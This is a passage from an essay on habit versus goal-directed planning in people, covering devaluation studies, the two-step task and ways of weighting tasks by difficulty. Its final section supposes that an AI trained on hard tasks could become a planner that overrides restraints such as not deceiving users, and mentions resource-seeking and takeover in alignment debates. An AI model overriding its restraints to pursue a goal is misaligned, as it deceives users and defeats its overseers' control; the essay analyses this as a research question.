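Ninety-nine trials is very little compared with years of walking home by the same route, so these failures don't show that people lack habits. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, changed the rule so that responding prevented the reward, but this test didn't reveal habits either. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training on a phone game did make people less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had practised more and won more, were more likely to remain goal-directed, which repetition alone can't explain.

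The trouble has at least two explanations. One is that people may form habits in these experiments but easily stop themselves from acting on them, because they have time to think and know exactly what has changed. Hommel and Wiers cite an old argument of this kind by the psychologist Kurt Lewin, that someone who has pushed door handles down thousands of times can lift one simply by intending to.

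The test may also give misleading results. Hommel and Wiers point out that human actions usually serve several motives, and satisfying one leaves the others. A participant who is full of crisps may still press for them because she wants to take some home. *The evaluation of devaluation* warns that researchers can mistake such goal-directed actions for habits, and replaces snacks with money, so that pressing for the devalued outcome means a loss. If its warning is right, even some of the positive results may not be evidence of habits.

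### Mixing two values

Researchers often explain the rats' behaviour by distinguishing model-free control, which uses stored values, from model-based control, which uses simulation. A stored value is a single number that doesn't specify what the reward was, so it stays high when the rat stops wanting pellets. A simulation includes pressing the lever, getting the pellet and eating it, so if eating the pellet is now worth nothing, pressing the lever is too.

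A common way to combine the two is a weighted average:

Q = *w* Q<sub>mb</sub> + (1 − *w*) Q<sub>mf</sub>

Here Q is the overall value of an action, Q<sub>mb</sub> is its model-based value, Q<sub>mf</sub> is its model-free value, and *w* runs from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based).

A hypothetical student, Ruth, is deciding how to revise for an exam whose format has just changed. When she thinks it through, she values solving practice problems at 0.6 and rereading her notes at 0.4. But rereading worked well for her at school, so her stored values are 0.3 for problems and 0.7 for rereading.

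| *w* | Practice problems | Rereading notes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | rereads |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | rereads |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.46 | solves problems |

The value of practice problems is 0.3 + 0.3*w* and the value of rereading is 0.7 − 0.3*w*, so she prefers practice problems only when *w* is above 2/3. If she weighted foresight and experience equally, she would still reread, because her stored values differ by more than her predictions do.

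### Which system should govern?

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain should use whichever system is less uncertain about an action's value, so the weight *w* is in effect either 0 or 1, though they note that a weighted average would also be possible. Ruth would solve problems if her simulated values had an uncertainty of 0.03 and her stored values 0.05, and would reread if the stored values' uncertainty fell to 0.02. The brain uses the more certain estimate even if it is the lower one. Uncertainty here means not knowing the odds, so someone who knows that a coin is fair is not uncertain in this sense, even though they can't predict the toss.

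The two systems are uncertain for different reasons. A planner uses experience efficiently, because one new fact about an outcome can change the value of every action that leads to that outcome. However, each step of its simulation can introduce errors, and these build up. Stored values need no simulation, but they take much more experience to become accurate, and they go out of date when the world changes.

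This explains the rats' behavior well. Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain than the stored values. After long training on one lever, the stored value becomes more certain. With a lever and a chain, the rat spreads its experience over more actions, so its stored values stay uncertain for longer. The food tray is one step closer to the meal than the lever, so the planner's estimates for it contain fewer errors. However, Daw and colleagues built their model with these findings in mind, and they aimed to reproduce the pattern rather than exact rates of pressing.

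They also reject the idea that habit irrationally interferes with planning. In their model, both systems serve the same ends, and habit takes over when it is likely to do better. This is awkward for the executive hypothesis's account of overrides. If Ruth walks to lectures without thinking, her executive hasn't lost control. But the model also gives planning a large role in new tasks, where the executive hypothesis most needs it.

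Something still has to compare the two uncertainties. *Hierarchical Action Control* says that nobody knows whether the brain has a mechanism for this. Such a mechanism need not be a homunculus, just as the basal ganglia are not one when they compare bids.

### The two-step task

Planning and habit usually lead to the same action, so researchers designed the *two-step task* to separate them. Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used a typical version in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* (2015). A participant chooses between two patterns, A and B. A leads to one pair of further patterns 70 per cent of the time and to another pair 30 per cent of the time, and B does the reverse. She then picks a pattern from the pair she reaches and wins a coin or nothing. The chance of winning with each of these four patterns changes gradually, so she has to keep adjusting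 her choices.

Choices made after an uncommon transition help distinguish model-free learning from planning. For example, a participant might choose A, land on the pair that usually follows B, and win. A model-free learner chooses A again because that choice was just rewarded. A planner switches to B because it leads to the winning pair 70 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for A.

People use both model-free learning and planning. *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations* found that participants tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, as model-free learning predicts, but that this tendency also depended on whether the choice had led to the reward through a common or a rare transition, as planning predicts. Participants with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts planned less.

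Planning takes up limited capacity, at least for beginners. *The Curse of Planning* reports that people relied more on model-free control while doing a demanding second task. This fits the executive hypothesis, since a limited-capacity process should plan less when it is busy.

People also plan more when planning earns them more reward. In the original two-step task, planning takes effort but doesn't earn more than model-free choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes a new version in which planning does earn more, and participants planned more in it. Other features of the new task, such as the possibility of losing points, might have prompted them to plan, so researchers have also varied the stakes within a single task. *Neurocognitive basis of model-based decision making and its metacontrol in childhood* describes one method, multiplying the reward by five on about half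 the trials. *Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* found more planning on high-stakes trials, and *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* found more when planning gave greater accuracy.

Whether someone plans or follows habit therefore depends on more than uncertainty. She may be more certain of her plan than of her habit and still not bother to plan when only a few pence are at stake. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes a more recent model that combines uncertainty and effort in a single cost-benefit calculation, much like the expected value of control.

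Novelty doesn't always make people plan more. *Need for cognition* also found that people planned less when the links between first choices and later pairs kept changing. *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* found that people planned more as a task became more complex, but fell back on model-free control when it was also very uncertain. Planning needs a usable model of the situation. Ruth's illness was new to her, but she knew how exams, doctors and university offices work. If she had fallen ill in a country whose institutions she didn't understand, she might have done whatever had worked at home.

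### How much of a day is habit?

Wendy Wood and colleagues (2002) had students write down once an hour what they were doing and thinking. Between a third and a half of their actions were things they did almost every day, usually in the same place. The students tended to think about something else while doing them.

*How habitual is everyday life?* (Rebar, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) separates starting an action from carrying it out. A person may decide after some thought to cycle into town, then pedal there without thinking. The researchers prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week and collected 3,755 reports. Habit had triggered 65 per cent of the actions, and people carried out 88 per cent of them automatically. AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* notes that habit often started exercise too, but people were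 less likely to complete it on autopilot than other actions.

In the study, 46 per cent of all actions were both habitual and intended, which may be its most useful figure. This fits the evidence that people with good self-control have good habits. Habit and intention often lead to the same action, so the contrast newspapers draw between autopilot and choice is misleading.

These figures rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour, which may be wrong. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied coffee drinking among 112 students and helping behaviour among 809 adults. Participants tended to attribute their behaviour to inner states such as mood rather than to habit, although habit strength predicted it at least as well as those states did. This suggests that people underestimate how habitual they are.

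However, an action done without thinking may not count as a habit under the devaluation test. Ruth makes tea on autopilot, but she would probably stop if she saw that the milk had gone off. Rebar's study did not change the value of what participants were doing to see whether they would carry on. Its figures measure how much of the day people get through without deliberation, and the share they would do regardless of the outcome could be far smaller. The figures also count every action equally, whether it is making a cup of tea or replying to a job offer.

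### What practice does to planning

On one account, practice moves work away from the executive. Shah and Barto (2009), in *Effect on Movement Selection of an Evolving Sensory Representation*, model skill learning as a transfer of control from planning areas of the cortex to the basal ganglia. Planning needs little experience but a lot of computation, so it makes sense to use planning at first and then let a simpler controller take over. Ruth's walk to the engineering building fits this account.

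Practice may also improve the executive's own search. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied people playing a version of four-in-a-row on a board of 36 squares, which is hard enough to require thought but simple enough for a computer to model in detail. They estimated how far ahead each player looked by fitting a model that searches through possible moves and replies. Stronger players looked further ahead, and players looked further ahead as they gained experience. The researchers found the same pattern in a very large set of games from a mobile app.

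If practice only replaced planning with habit, experienced players should have searched less. But research on chess gives more support to the idea that practice transfers control from planning to habit. Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess players to think aloud in the 1930s and 1940s, found that grandmasters didn't look much further ahead than strong amateurs but noticed good moves sooner. Bruce Burns (2004) found that results in blitz chess, which leaves players very little time to search, accounted for up to 81 per cent of the differences in their overall skill.

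These findings conflict less than they seem to, because recognising good moves reduces the work of searching. A player who considers ten moves at every turn has to examine 10³ = 1,000 lines of play to look three turns ahead. If practice teaches her to notice only the four moves worth considering, she can look five turns ahead for about the same effort, since 4⁵ = 1,024. Her executive would be searching further only because a subsystem had learned which moves to ignore.

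*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* supports the idea that good planning depends on more than the planner. It found that patients with damage to the ventromedial area, which helps to represent value, searched less deeply in a four-in-a-row game and tended to overlook relevant information. Neither they nor the healthy participants showed any model-based planning on the two-step task, although both groups could plan in the harder game, so a low score on the two-step task doesn't mean that a person can't plan.

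People can also use learned values to judge what lies beyond the point where their planning stops. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal-directed spectrum*, people completed about 400 trials of a three-stage task. They seemed to plan a limited number of steps ahead and use stored values for the rest, and time pressure made them plan fewer steps ahead. Similarly, Ruth can plan as far as the August resits and rely on a general feeling that passing exams is good, without simulating the career that follows.

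Economides and colleagues tested whether practice helps people plan while doing a second task. While choosing a pattern, participants also had to remember two numbers shown in different sizes. After each trial, they had to say which side had held either the physically larger number or the one with the higher value. This extra task lowered *w* by an average of 0.12 in 22 beginners. Another 23 people first practised the two-step task without the numbers for two days. When the numbers were added on the third day, the extra task had no detectable effect on their *w*.

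With only 23 people, the study could have missed a small difference. But when the beginners kept practising both tasks together, their *w* under load rose by 0.32 between the first day and the third. Practice seems to have made them better at planning while busy. If it had simply turned planning into habit, we would expect *w* to have fallen.

What changed in their heads is less clear. They may have needed less capacity to simulate outcomes or to do other parts of the task, such as recognising the patterns. Economides and colleagues also suggest that people may learn to do the calculation at the end of each trial and store the result. They could then use the stored value to make their next choice, although that value would have come from planning. Ruth may do something similar when she decides on Sunday what she will say if the contractor rings. When he does, she hardly has to think.

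### Planning without an executive

These experiments are evidence about the two hypotheses only if the executive carries out model-based control, and there are reasons to doubt that it always does. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes rats that learned to plan in a rat version of the two-step task, in which they poked ports to get water. Rats have a prefrontal cortex, so they may have some kind of executive, but few people would credit them with the reflective kind that could keep pursuing a degree for four years.

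Planning that no longer competes for the executive's limited capacity is arguably no longer done by the executive, even if it still involves simulating outcomes. A supporter of the subsystem hypothesis can therefore say that the trained participants have acquired a subsystem that plans within one familiar task. A supporter of the executive hypothesis can reply that the participants needed the executive to acquire it, and the load results for beginners suggest that this is right.

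In the Brains Blog roundtable, the psychologist Agnes Moors argues that goal-directed processes can be automatic. Psychologists have usually treated habit as the default, with goal-directed thought taking over when a person has enough time, capacity and motivation. Moors thinks that both often run automatically and in parallel, and that the goal-directed process normally determines what the person does. In her view, an apparent conflict between habit and reason is a conflict between two goals. Someone who keeps smoking against her own judgment may be pursuing relief from stress, which a cigarette is very likely to bring, over health, which one day's abstinence is unlikely to affect. A person who eats under stress when she is already full may be eating to calm down.

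The failures to produce habits in the laboratory are good evidence for Moors's view. Her argument that the goal-directed process should win because it is both automatic and flexible is weaker, since brains don't always do what would be best. She also risks explaining away any apparent habit by proposing another goal. She answers that researchers can test for the other goal by satisfying it and seeing whether the behaviour stops. If the stressed eater went on eating after researchers gave her another way to calm down, habit would become the better explanation.

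If Moors is right, much of Ruth's goal-directed behaviour needs no supervision, which favours the subsystem hypothesis. However, pursuing a goal automatically by familiar means differs from working out a new way to reach it. Asking for a deferral required a new plan, but choosing a cigarette for quick relief does not.

Other critics think a division into two kinds of control is too coarse. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues call the link between habits and model-free learning tenuous. The phone-game study gives them some support, because model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour rather than habit. Collins and Cockburn argue that the split can distort the questions researchers ask and narrow their view of how people learn. *Hierarchical Action Control* adds that it is hard to tell what people have learned in multi-stage tasks, or whether they see the task as the experimenter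 does.

Ruth's request for a deferral is hard to fit into two categories. She looked up the rules and worked out which dates were possible. She chose to write to one tutor rather than another because he had been kind to her before, and she opened the letter with a phrase she uses in every formal email. A single value of *w* for that afternoon would average over several different kinds of work.

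## How to weight tasks by difficulty

The claim that human coherence comes mainly from the executive is a claim about an average, so it depends on how much each act counts. In an example with invented numbers, Ruth performs 100 acts in one week of her degree. Ninety are routine, such as walking to a lecture, and the executive does 5 per cent of the work in each. Nine are unfamiliar, such as setting up a new piece of lab equipment, and the executive does 40 per cent of the work in each. One is a hard decision, her answer to the contractor, and the executive does 80 per cent of the work.

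| Way of counting | Weight of each routine, unfamiliar and hard act | Executive's share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Every act equally | 1, 1, 1 | 9% |
| Hard acts heavily | 1, 10, 100 | 43% |
| By the computation each act needs | 100, 30, 10 | 6% |

In the second row, for example, the executive's part is 90 × 0.05 × 1 + 9 × 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 0.8 × 100 = 120.5, out of a weighted total of 90 + 90 + 100 = 280. Ruth does the same things in all three rows.

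The executive's share stays between 5 and 80 per cent under any set of weights, a range wide enough to support either hypothesis. If the unfamiliar acts keep their weight of 10, the hard decision has to count as much as 165 routine acts before the executive's share reaches half. That weight may be defensible, since one wrong answer to the contractor could have ended the degree. But anyone who chooses it needs a reason other than the result it produces. Surveys that find that habit triggers about two-thirds of people's actions use the first row's weights, usually without justification.

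### Ways to measure difficulty

To weight tasks by difficulty, we need a measure of difficulty, and the obvious measures disagree. These are rough guesses at how four of Ruth's tasks would score on them.

| Task | Felt effort | Failure rate | Novelty | Length of plan | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a crowded station | low | low | low | a minute | very high |
| Multiplying 17 by 24 mentally | high | high | low | a minute | tiny |
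| Asking for a deferral | moderate | low | high | weeks | moderate |
| Following the degree timetable | moderate | moderate | low | years | very high in total |

People usually mean felt effort when they call a task difficult, but felt effort is the worst measure for this purpose. Kurzban and his colleagues argue that a task feels effortful because it occupies executive mechanisms that the person could be using for something else. If so, weighting tasks by effort means weighting them by how much the executive does, which is the very thing in dispute. If effort were exactly proportional to the executive's share of each act, weighting Ruth's week by effort would raise the executive's share of the week from 9 to 26 per cent. The share would rise in any week where the executive does more in some acts than in others, because those acts would count for more, so the rise is no evidence for the executive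 hypothesis.

Failure rate can at least be measured without reference to a central executive. Suppose that Ruth's week goes well only if all 100 acts do, and that she has a 70 per cent chance of getting the hard decision right. If she gets each routine act right 99.9 per cent of the time, she has about a 91 per cent chance of getting all ninety right, so the decision is more likely to spoil the week. At 99.5 per cent, her chance of getting all ninety right falls to 64 per cent, and the routine acts become the greater risk. Which kind of act deserves more attention therefore depends on a difference in reliability that Ruth would never notice.

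Novelty is more relevant, because behaviour counts as goal-directed only if it can adjust to new obstacles. In the dialogue between Gillen and mattmacdermott, Gillen argues that stored plans and knowledge help least when an obstacle is new, and that it is then especially hard to tell which stored plans no longer apply. His example is an AI that carries out a truly original six-month research project. He claims he could find more than ten parts of the project that differ more from the AI's training data than a scheme to acquire extra computer chips would.

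However, whether a task is new depends on who is doing it. Ruth's request for a deferral was new to her, but it was the fortieth that month for the secretary who opened it. Gillen admits that he has no good definition of "different", and mattmacdermott replies that it depends on how the learner stores what it knows. His example is a language model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Gillen says people have the same sort of gap, since knowing the alphabet doesn't enable anyone to recite it backwards quickly.

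Even so, novelty has one great advantage over felt effort as a measure of difficulty, because it leaves open which part of the mind handles a task. mattmacdermott points out that a chess program with excellent stored judgments about positions plays far more coherently than one with crude judgments, though both search in the same way. Similarly, people who cope well with new obstacles might have better stored judgments, and no more of an executive than anyone else.

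The length of a plan is a less useful guide than one might expect. Arctic terns fly from one end of the earth to the other every year, and nobody supposes they work out the route in advance. Ruth's plan lasted four years, but the university had written most of it down before she arrived. Even in a long plan, each step can simply prompt the next. Length matters as a source of novelty, because a longer plan has more chances to go wrong in ways it didn't cover.

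### What people find easy

The 6 per cent in the first table came from computation, the last of the five measures. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that programmers could fairly easily get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. This observation is known as *Moravec's paradox*. Moravec thought that people see and move without trying because evolution had improved these abilities over an enormous time. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and held that it works only because much older and mostly unconscious abilities support it.

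If he was right, people rank their own activities by difficulty nearly backwards. Ruth crosses a station full of commuters without thinking about it, though she has to recognise dozens of moving bodies, predict where each will go and keep her balance. Deciding about a job takes less computation, because she only has to compare a handful of facts. Weighting tasks by computation therefore gives most of the credit to the subsystems for perception, prediction and movement.

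Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, adds two conditions to the argument. Evolution should have optimised a skill heavily only if the skill is old and being better at it greatly improved survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old, but being good at it brought little benefit when others were bad at it, at least until human culture began to develop quickly. The general reasoning that distinguishes people from chimpanzees is too recent for evolution to have optimised it much.

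In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that AI researchers like the paradox because it comes with an appealing story, not because evidence supports it, and he calls the evolutionary argument flawed. He thinks the paradox describes which problems researchers find worth working on. This is a serious objection, because if researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy or hopeless for both people and machines, the tasks they do discuss will tend to be easy for one and hard for the other, even if there is no general rule.

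Epoch AI itself points out that the story also needs correcting, because the human genome is too small to hold a trained brain. Evolution therefore can't have directly stored a billion years of experience there. It produced a brain that learns, and each person then does the learning. Ruth had to learn to see and walk, just as she later had to learn calculus. Evolution had prepared her much better for seeing and walking, but the difference between these ancient skills and recent ones is in how readily she learned them.

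Even if Moravec was right about all of it, computation would not be the right way to weight tasks. It measures how much machinery a task needs, not what directs that machinery. A steering wheel takes far less engineering than an engine, but a driver needs both to reach a destination. Weighting by computation also presupposes an answer in favor of distributed subsystems, just as weighting by felt effort presupposes one in favor of a central executive. The executive has limited capacity by definition, so a measure based on the amount of processing will give it little weight.

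### Reasons to count hard tasks for more

One reason to weight hard tasks heavily is that they seem to separate people from other animals. Chimpanzees also navigate, get food and notice when a companion is in a bad mood. If they can manage some version of all ninety of Ruth's routine acts, those acts can't explain why she can pursue a degree and a chimpanzee can't. If we leave out the routine acts and count the other ten equally, the executive's share is 44 per cent.

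But some of what Ruth does without effort is beyond a chimpanzee. She reads a timetable, jokes about a lecturer, and obeys a sign about waiting her turn at the printer. If thirty of the ninety routine acts are like this, we have to put them back, and the executive's share drops to 15 per cent. So the comparison with apes supports giving extra weight to what only people can do. Those tasks overlap with the ones people find hard, but they also include many that people learned as small children and now do automatically.

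Another reason to give hard tasks more weight is that they make better tests. Ruth could make ninety walks to the library from habit or with the degree in mind, but we learn something about her from how she handles the missed exams. This seems right, but it's a reason to look harder at such cases when we gather evidence, not yet a reason to say that they make up more of her goal-directedness. Similarly, examiners include difficult questions to tell good students from very good ones, but that doesn't mean those questions cover most of the syllabus.

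A more ambitious argument is that difficult work requires a kind of reflection that easy work never needs. In late 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, had a long exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organisation. Karnofsky summarised it in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, and Soares broadly endorsed the summary. According to the summary, Soares thinks that research that really moves a field forward requires people to keep asking, "What am I actually trying to do here and why?"

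One example is an alignment researcher called Alice, who is working out what each unit in an artificial neural network does. For a long time the next step is obvious, because when she finishes one unit she starts another. Once she has finished them all, her plan gives little guidance on what to do next, so she has to go back to what she wanted to understand in the first place. Something that had only learned to imitate her might do things that look like research up close, such as decoding the first unit again or writing many pages that bring it no closer to an answer.

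Soares also claims, and Karnofsky is partly sympathetic, that adjusting one's research to fit one's larger goals is hard to separate from adjusting the goals themselves. A person who keeps asking what she is trying to do may conclude that she only ever cared about Y, not X as she had supposed. If Soares is right, the hardest human work depends on a reflective executive that can revise its own aims, and this dependence will barely show up in an average over ordinary weeks.

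Soares was about 85 per cent confident in the wider argument about AI that includes this point, and said his confidence came from working through imagined cases. Karnofsky has a different sense of how creative work goes, and can picture something doing arbitrarily good research while being stupid in many ways and not especially reflective. Readers of the exchange also disagreed. One thought that even purely mental tasks need reflection, because people have to plan how to think about a problem and examine their methods. Another doubted that top scientists have done much soul-searching. A third, drawing on several weeks spent trying to prove something that turned out to be false, agreed that researchers have to reflect in this way but thought they spend most of their time looking for the few useful ideas among an enormous number of possible ones.

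If the third reader is right, good researchers may notice promising ideas much as grandmasters notice good moves, through trained perception without an executive directing it. Asking "why am I doing this?" also seems to lead less reliably to "what do I really want?" than Soares suggests. Ruth can abandon her design for a footbridge and ask what the bridge was supposed to do without wondering whether she wants to be an engineer.

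### Stepping back

James Lucassen describes the ability Soares has in mind more exactly in his essay *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*. He calls it "stepping back", which means dropping an approach that no longer looks promising, returning to the goal behind it and choosing another approach. People would fail at long tasks if they never stepped back, because they would stick with their first idea however badly it went, or if they did so constantly, because they would keep starting new approaches without making progress on any. Lucassen's ideal is to step back if and only if doing so would change what one does next.

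In his everyday example, he changes approach six times in about thirty seconds. Stuck on a proof, he tries a different technique, then a different intermediate result, then gives up and goes for a snack. On the way, he fumbles for the light switch. When he can't find it, he feels along the wall methodically, and when that fails, he fetches his phone to use as a torch.

These small cases weaken any argument for a central executive that draws on Soares. A person can stop patting a wall without a reflective executive. Lucassen describes stepping back as a low-level ability that people use all day in unrelated activities, and he says this is why it should spread easily between them. If a subsystem can learn to step back, as it learns other things that have worked, then hard tasks could require a lot of stepping back without demanding much of the executive.

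Lucassen also admits that people are bad at it where it would matter most. They follow the default course and work hard for purposes they have lost sight of. One reader reported continuing a neuroscience degree for a couple of years after proper reflection would have shown that it was useless for the reader's goals. Sunk costs and a sense of what was normal kept the reader going. To an observer, the reader would have looked as steadfast as Ruth, which should trouble anyone who admires her.

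The same reader suggested that this happens because people usually step back when an approach has failed. Small failures happen all the time, but most people's life plans are fairly easy and seldom fail in a way that forces them to reconsider. Difficult work fails often, so people doing it should often return to their larger goals. Lucassen began to reply that failure in his own research had made him abandon large parts of his plans but had never led him to ask whether he should be doing such research at all. Then he realised that this wasn't true and conceded the point. He concluded that people step back from a goal when it turns out to be a bad way of achieving the larger goal behind it, or in other words too difficult.

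This gives difficulty a causal role, which felt effort lacked. If we define difficulty by effort, hard tasks involve the executive by definition. On Lucassen's account, they involve more reconsideration because attempts at them fail more often, which researchers could check. There is a little evidence from machines. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in a paper with the same title as the essay, found that larger and more capable language models of the time stepped back more, though this doesn't show what happens in people.

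When applied to Ruth, the account raises one problem for the executive hypothesis. Her second year was dull, but nothing went wrong, so she may have got through it because she never asked herself what she wanted. A student who asked herself that every month would have had many more occasions to leave. Reflection could still have helped after Ruth missed her exams, when she could no longer carry on as before. So a hard moment may engage an executive that would have made her other three and a half years less coherent if it had been constantly active.

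### Hard for whom?

Ngo, who doubted that human dominance required a grand plan, has also questioned whether difficult tasks require agency. He was responding to *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It argues that if you ranked every possible plan for something hard, such as curing cancer, by how likely it is to work, most of the plans near the top would involve consequentialist behaviour and acquiring resources, because these are effective ways to achieve almost anything.

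Ngo kept the argument but replaced the task with a range of others, including beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers), founding a billion-dollar company, and, at the far end, taking over the galaxy. The wording works equally well for all of them. But it gives the wrong result for chess, since a program can beat a grandmaster without acquiring anything, and Ngo was willing to grant that it gives the right result for the galaxy. So something other than difficulty for people must separate the two ends of the list, and the argument doesn't establish what that is or whether curing cancer belongs with chess or with taking over the galaxy.

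He accepts that *people* need a lot of agency to cure cancer. But people are badly optimised for many kinds of abstract thinking, he says, which is why machines beat them at chess so easily. Evolution has optimised them much more for agency, so he would be surprised if a much less agentic system couldn't outdo them at a range of intellectual tasks. Rodney Brooks similarly complained that early AI researchers equated intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging".

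Several readers tried to explain what separates the tasks. One observed that a program for any of them would probably have to search through actions and evaluate their consequences, as chess programs do. The same reader proposed that whether a system can do a task safely depends on how hard the task is and how entangled it is with the rest of the world. A proof is hard but self-contained, while running a company involves dealing with customers, rivals and a landlord. Another reader pointed out that a person who had to beat a grandmaster by any means would get a good chess program instead of studying chess. Ngo thought this missed his point, because a strong agent will behave like an agent whatever task it gets, and he wanted to know how little agency the task itself requires.

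The proposal about entanglement seems the most useful here. Tasks that depend more on other people and on events outside the person's control present more varied obstacles. By that standard, Ruth's letter to the exams office was a better exercise in goal-directedness than her fluid mechanics problems, though she found the problems much harder.

Ngo's list concerns what a task requires, and our question is how people do it. A calculator can multiply 17 by 24 with nothing like an executive, but Ruth, doing it in her head, has to hold the digits in mind and work through the steps. So the list doesn't show that the executive contributes little when people do hard things. It does show that we would be unwise to use difficulty as a stand-in for goal-directedness, because weighting Ruth's week by difficulty alone would give the executive a lot of credit for arithmetic.

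Ngo thinks that evolution has optimised people heavily for agency, which seems to conflict with Epoch AI's view that the reasoning that sets people apart is too new to have been heavily optimised. Both could be right if agency consists mostly of things other than reasoning. Wanting things, persisting, noticing a rival and seizing an opportunity are all far older than planning a career. If evolution mainly optimised those older abilities, Ngo's remark supports the subsystem hypothesis more than the executive hypothesis.

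### When success needs both

Often we can't divide the credit for a single act into, say, 80 per cent for the executive and 20 for the subsystems, although the arithmetic about Ruth's week assumed we could. Suppose an ancestor of ours with an apelike executive and apelike subsystems tries something difficult, such as crossing a mountain range in winter, and we then improve one part or both to the human level. The numbers are again invented.

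| Executive | Subsystems | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| apelike | apelike | 0.1 |
| human | apelike | 0.2 |
| apelike | human | 0.3 |
| human | human | 0.8 |

Improving both parts adds 0.7. How much of that does each deserve?

We could take a person with both improvements and remove one. Without the better executive, the chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so we credit the executive with 0.5. Without the better subsystems, it falls to 0.2, so we credit them with 0.6. These credits add up to 1.1, but the two improvements together raised the chance of success by only 0.7. Studies of brain damage also judge a part by what people lose without it, so even a perfect study of that kind could find that each of two parts accounts for most of what people can do.

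Starting from the ancestor has the opposite defect. The better executive alone adds 0.1 and the better subsystems alone add 0.2, which leaves 0.4 credited to neither, because it appears only when the traveller has both. She might need the better executive to plan how much food to carry, and the better subsystems to read the snow and make her dread the cold early enough to turn back.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed sharing such gains by adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each part adds. The executive adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 0.3. The subsystems add 0.2 if they come first and 0.6 if they come second, an average of 0.4. Unlike the other methods' figures, these *Shapley values* add up to exactly the total gain of 0.7.

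They do so by cutting the unclaimed 0.4 in half. That is a reasonable convention, but no fact about the traveller makes it correct. The result also depends on how many parts we count. Suppose we count two subsystems, one that predicts and one that values, and improving either is useless without the other. The chances in the table stay the same, but there are now six orders instead of two, and the executive comes last, where it adds 0.5, in only a third of them. Its value drops from 0.30 to about 0.23, the same as each subsystem's. With nineteen subsystems, all indispensable, the executive would get 0.12.

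So a supporter of the subsystem hypothesis could win the argument by listing more subsystems, and a supporter of the executive could respond by dividing it into switching, maintenance and inhibition. For a task like this one, it would be more honest to report the four chances of success than to turn them into two shares.

Weighting tasks by difficulty makes it even harder to divide credit between the two parts. In routine acts, one part can usually do nearly everything, so it matters little how we divide credit for the rest. But in crossing the mountains, more than half of the gain comes from combining the parts. The more heavily we weight such tasks, the more of our total consists of success that neither part would have achieved alone.

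### Weights for different questions

The right weights depend on what we are trying to explain. If we want to know how people get through an ordinary day, every act should count equally, or perhaps every minute. On Ruth's invented figures, this weighting clearly favors the subsystems. That answer is useful to someone designing a kitchen or a road junction, because most of the people who use it will be thinking about something else.

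To explain why people can do what chimpanzees can't, we should give full weight to tasks only people can do, even if people find them easy, and no weight to tasks both can do, even if they take a lot of computation. The executive and the subsystems may both have improved, so we also have to say how we divide the gains that depend on both. In principle, we could divide them according to which improved first. In the example about the mountains, if the subsystems improved first, they added 0.2 and the executive then added 0.5. If the executive improved first, it added 0.1 and the subsystems then added 0.6. Nobody knows the order, and the two probably improved together in small steps.

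Comparing Ruth with her flatmate requires yet another set of weights. An act matters to the extent that the two handled it differently and that it affected who stayed. Suppose he would also have turned the contractor down, but had stopped going to morning lectures by November of his second year. Then the hard decision should get no weight in explaining why she graduated and he didn't, and the ninety routine acts should get nearly all of it. Similarly, someone comparing Ruth's Tuesdays with her Thursdays should look for whatever differs between them, which could be as small as where she left her phone.

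To predict how someone will cope with trouble she has never met, we should weight tasks by their novelty, and by the variety of their obstacles more than by how hard each one feels. The central-executive account has its best chance of succeeding on this question. But we also have the least evidence on it from Ruth, because in four years she had only one serious illness and two job offers, and by the second offer she had already practised saying no.

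## What each answer implies about AI agents

AI alignment researchers also want to predict how an agent will cope with trouble it has never met. Their agents are AI systems that take many actions in a row to complete a task, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. Nobody can test such a system on every obstacle in advance, so some researchers reason from people:

1. People pursue long-term goals because their minds have a certain structure.
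2. Hard tasks require that structure.
3. If developers train an AI on hard tasks, they will therefore produce something like it.
4. It will have the same effects in a machine as it has in people.

If the structure is an executive, training AI systems on hard tasks might produce a general planner. Developers also train these systems to observe restraints, such as not deceiving users, and the planner could override a restraint that stood in the way of its goal, much as Ruth overrides her wish to stay in bed. If the structure is a set of subsystems, an AI might instead become more competent by acquiring better subsystems, without ever forming an aim that it pursued in every situation.

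Neither conclusion quite follows. A person can use an executive to evade a restraint as well as to enforce one. Ruth uses hers to stick with her degree, while an embezzler uses his to stay calm while falsifying the accounts. An AI without a general planner could still do harm if one of its subsystems had learned the wrong thing. The third step is also doubtful, since chess programs beat grandmasters without playing as people do.

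### A research project that runs short

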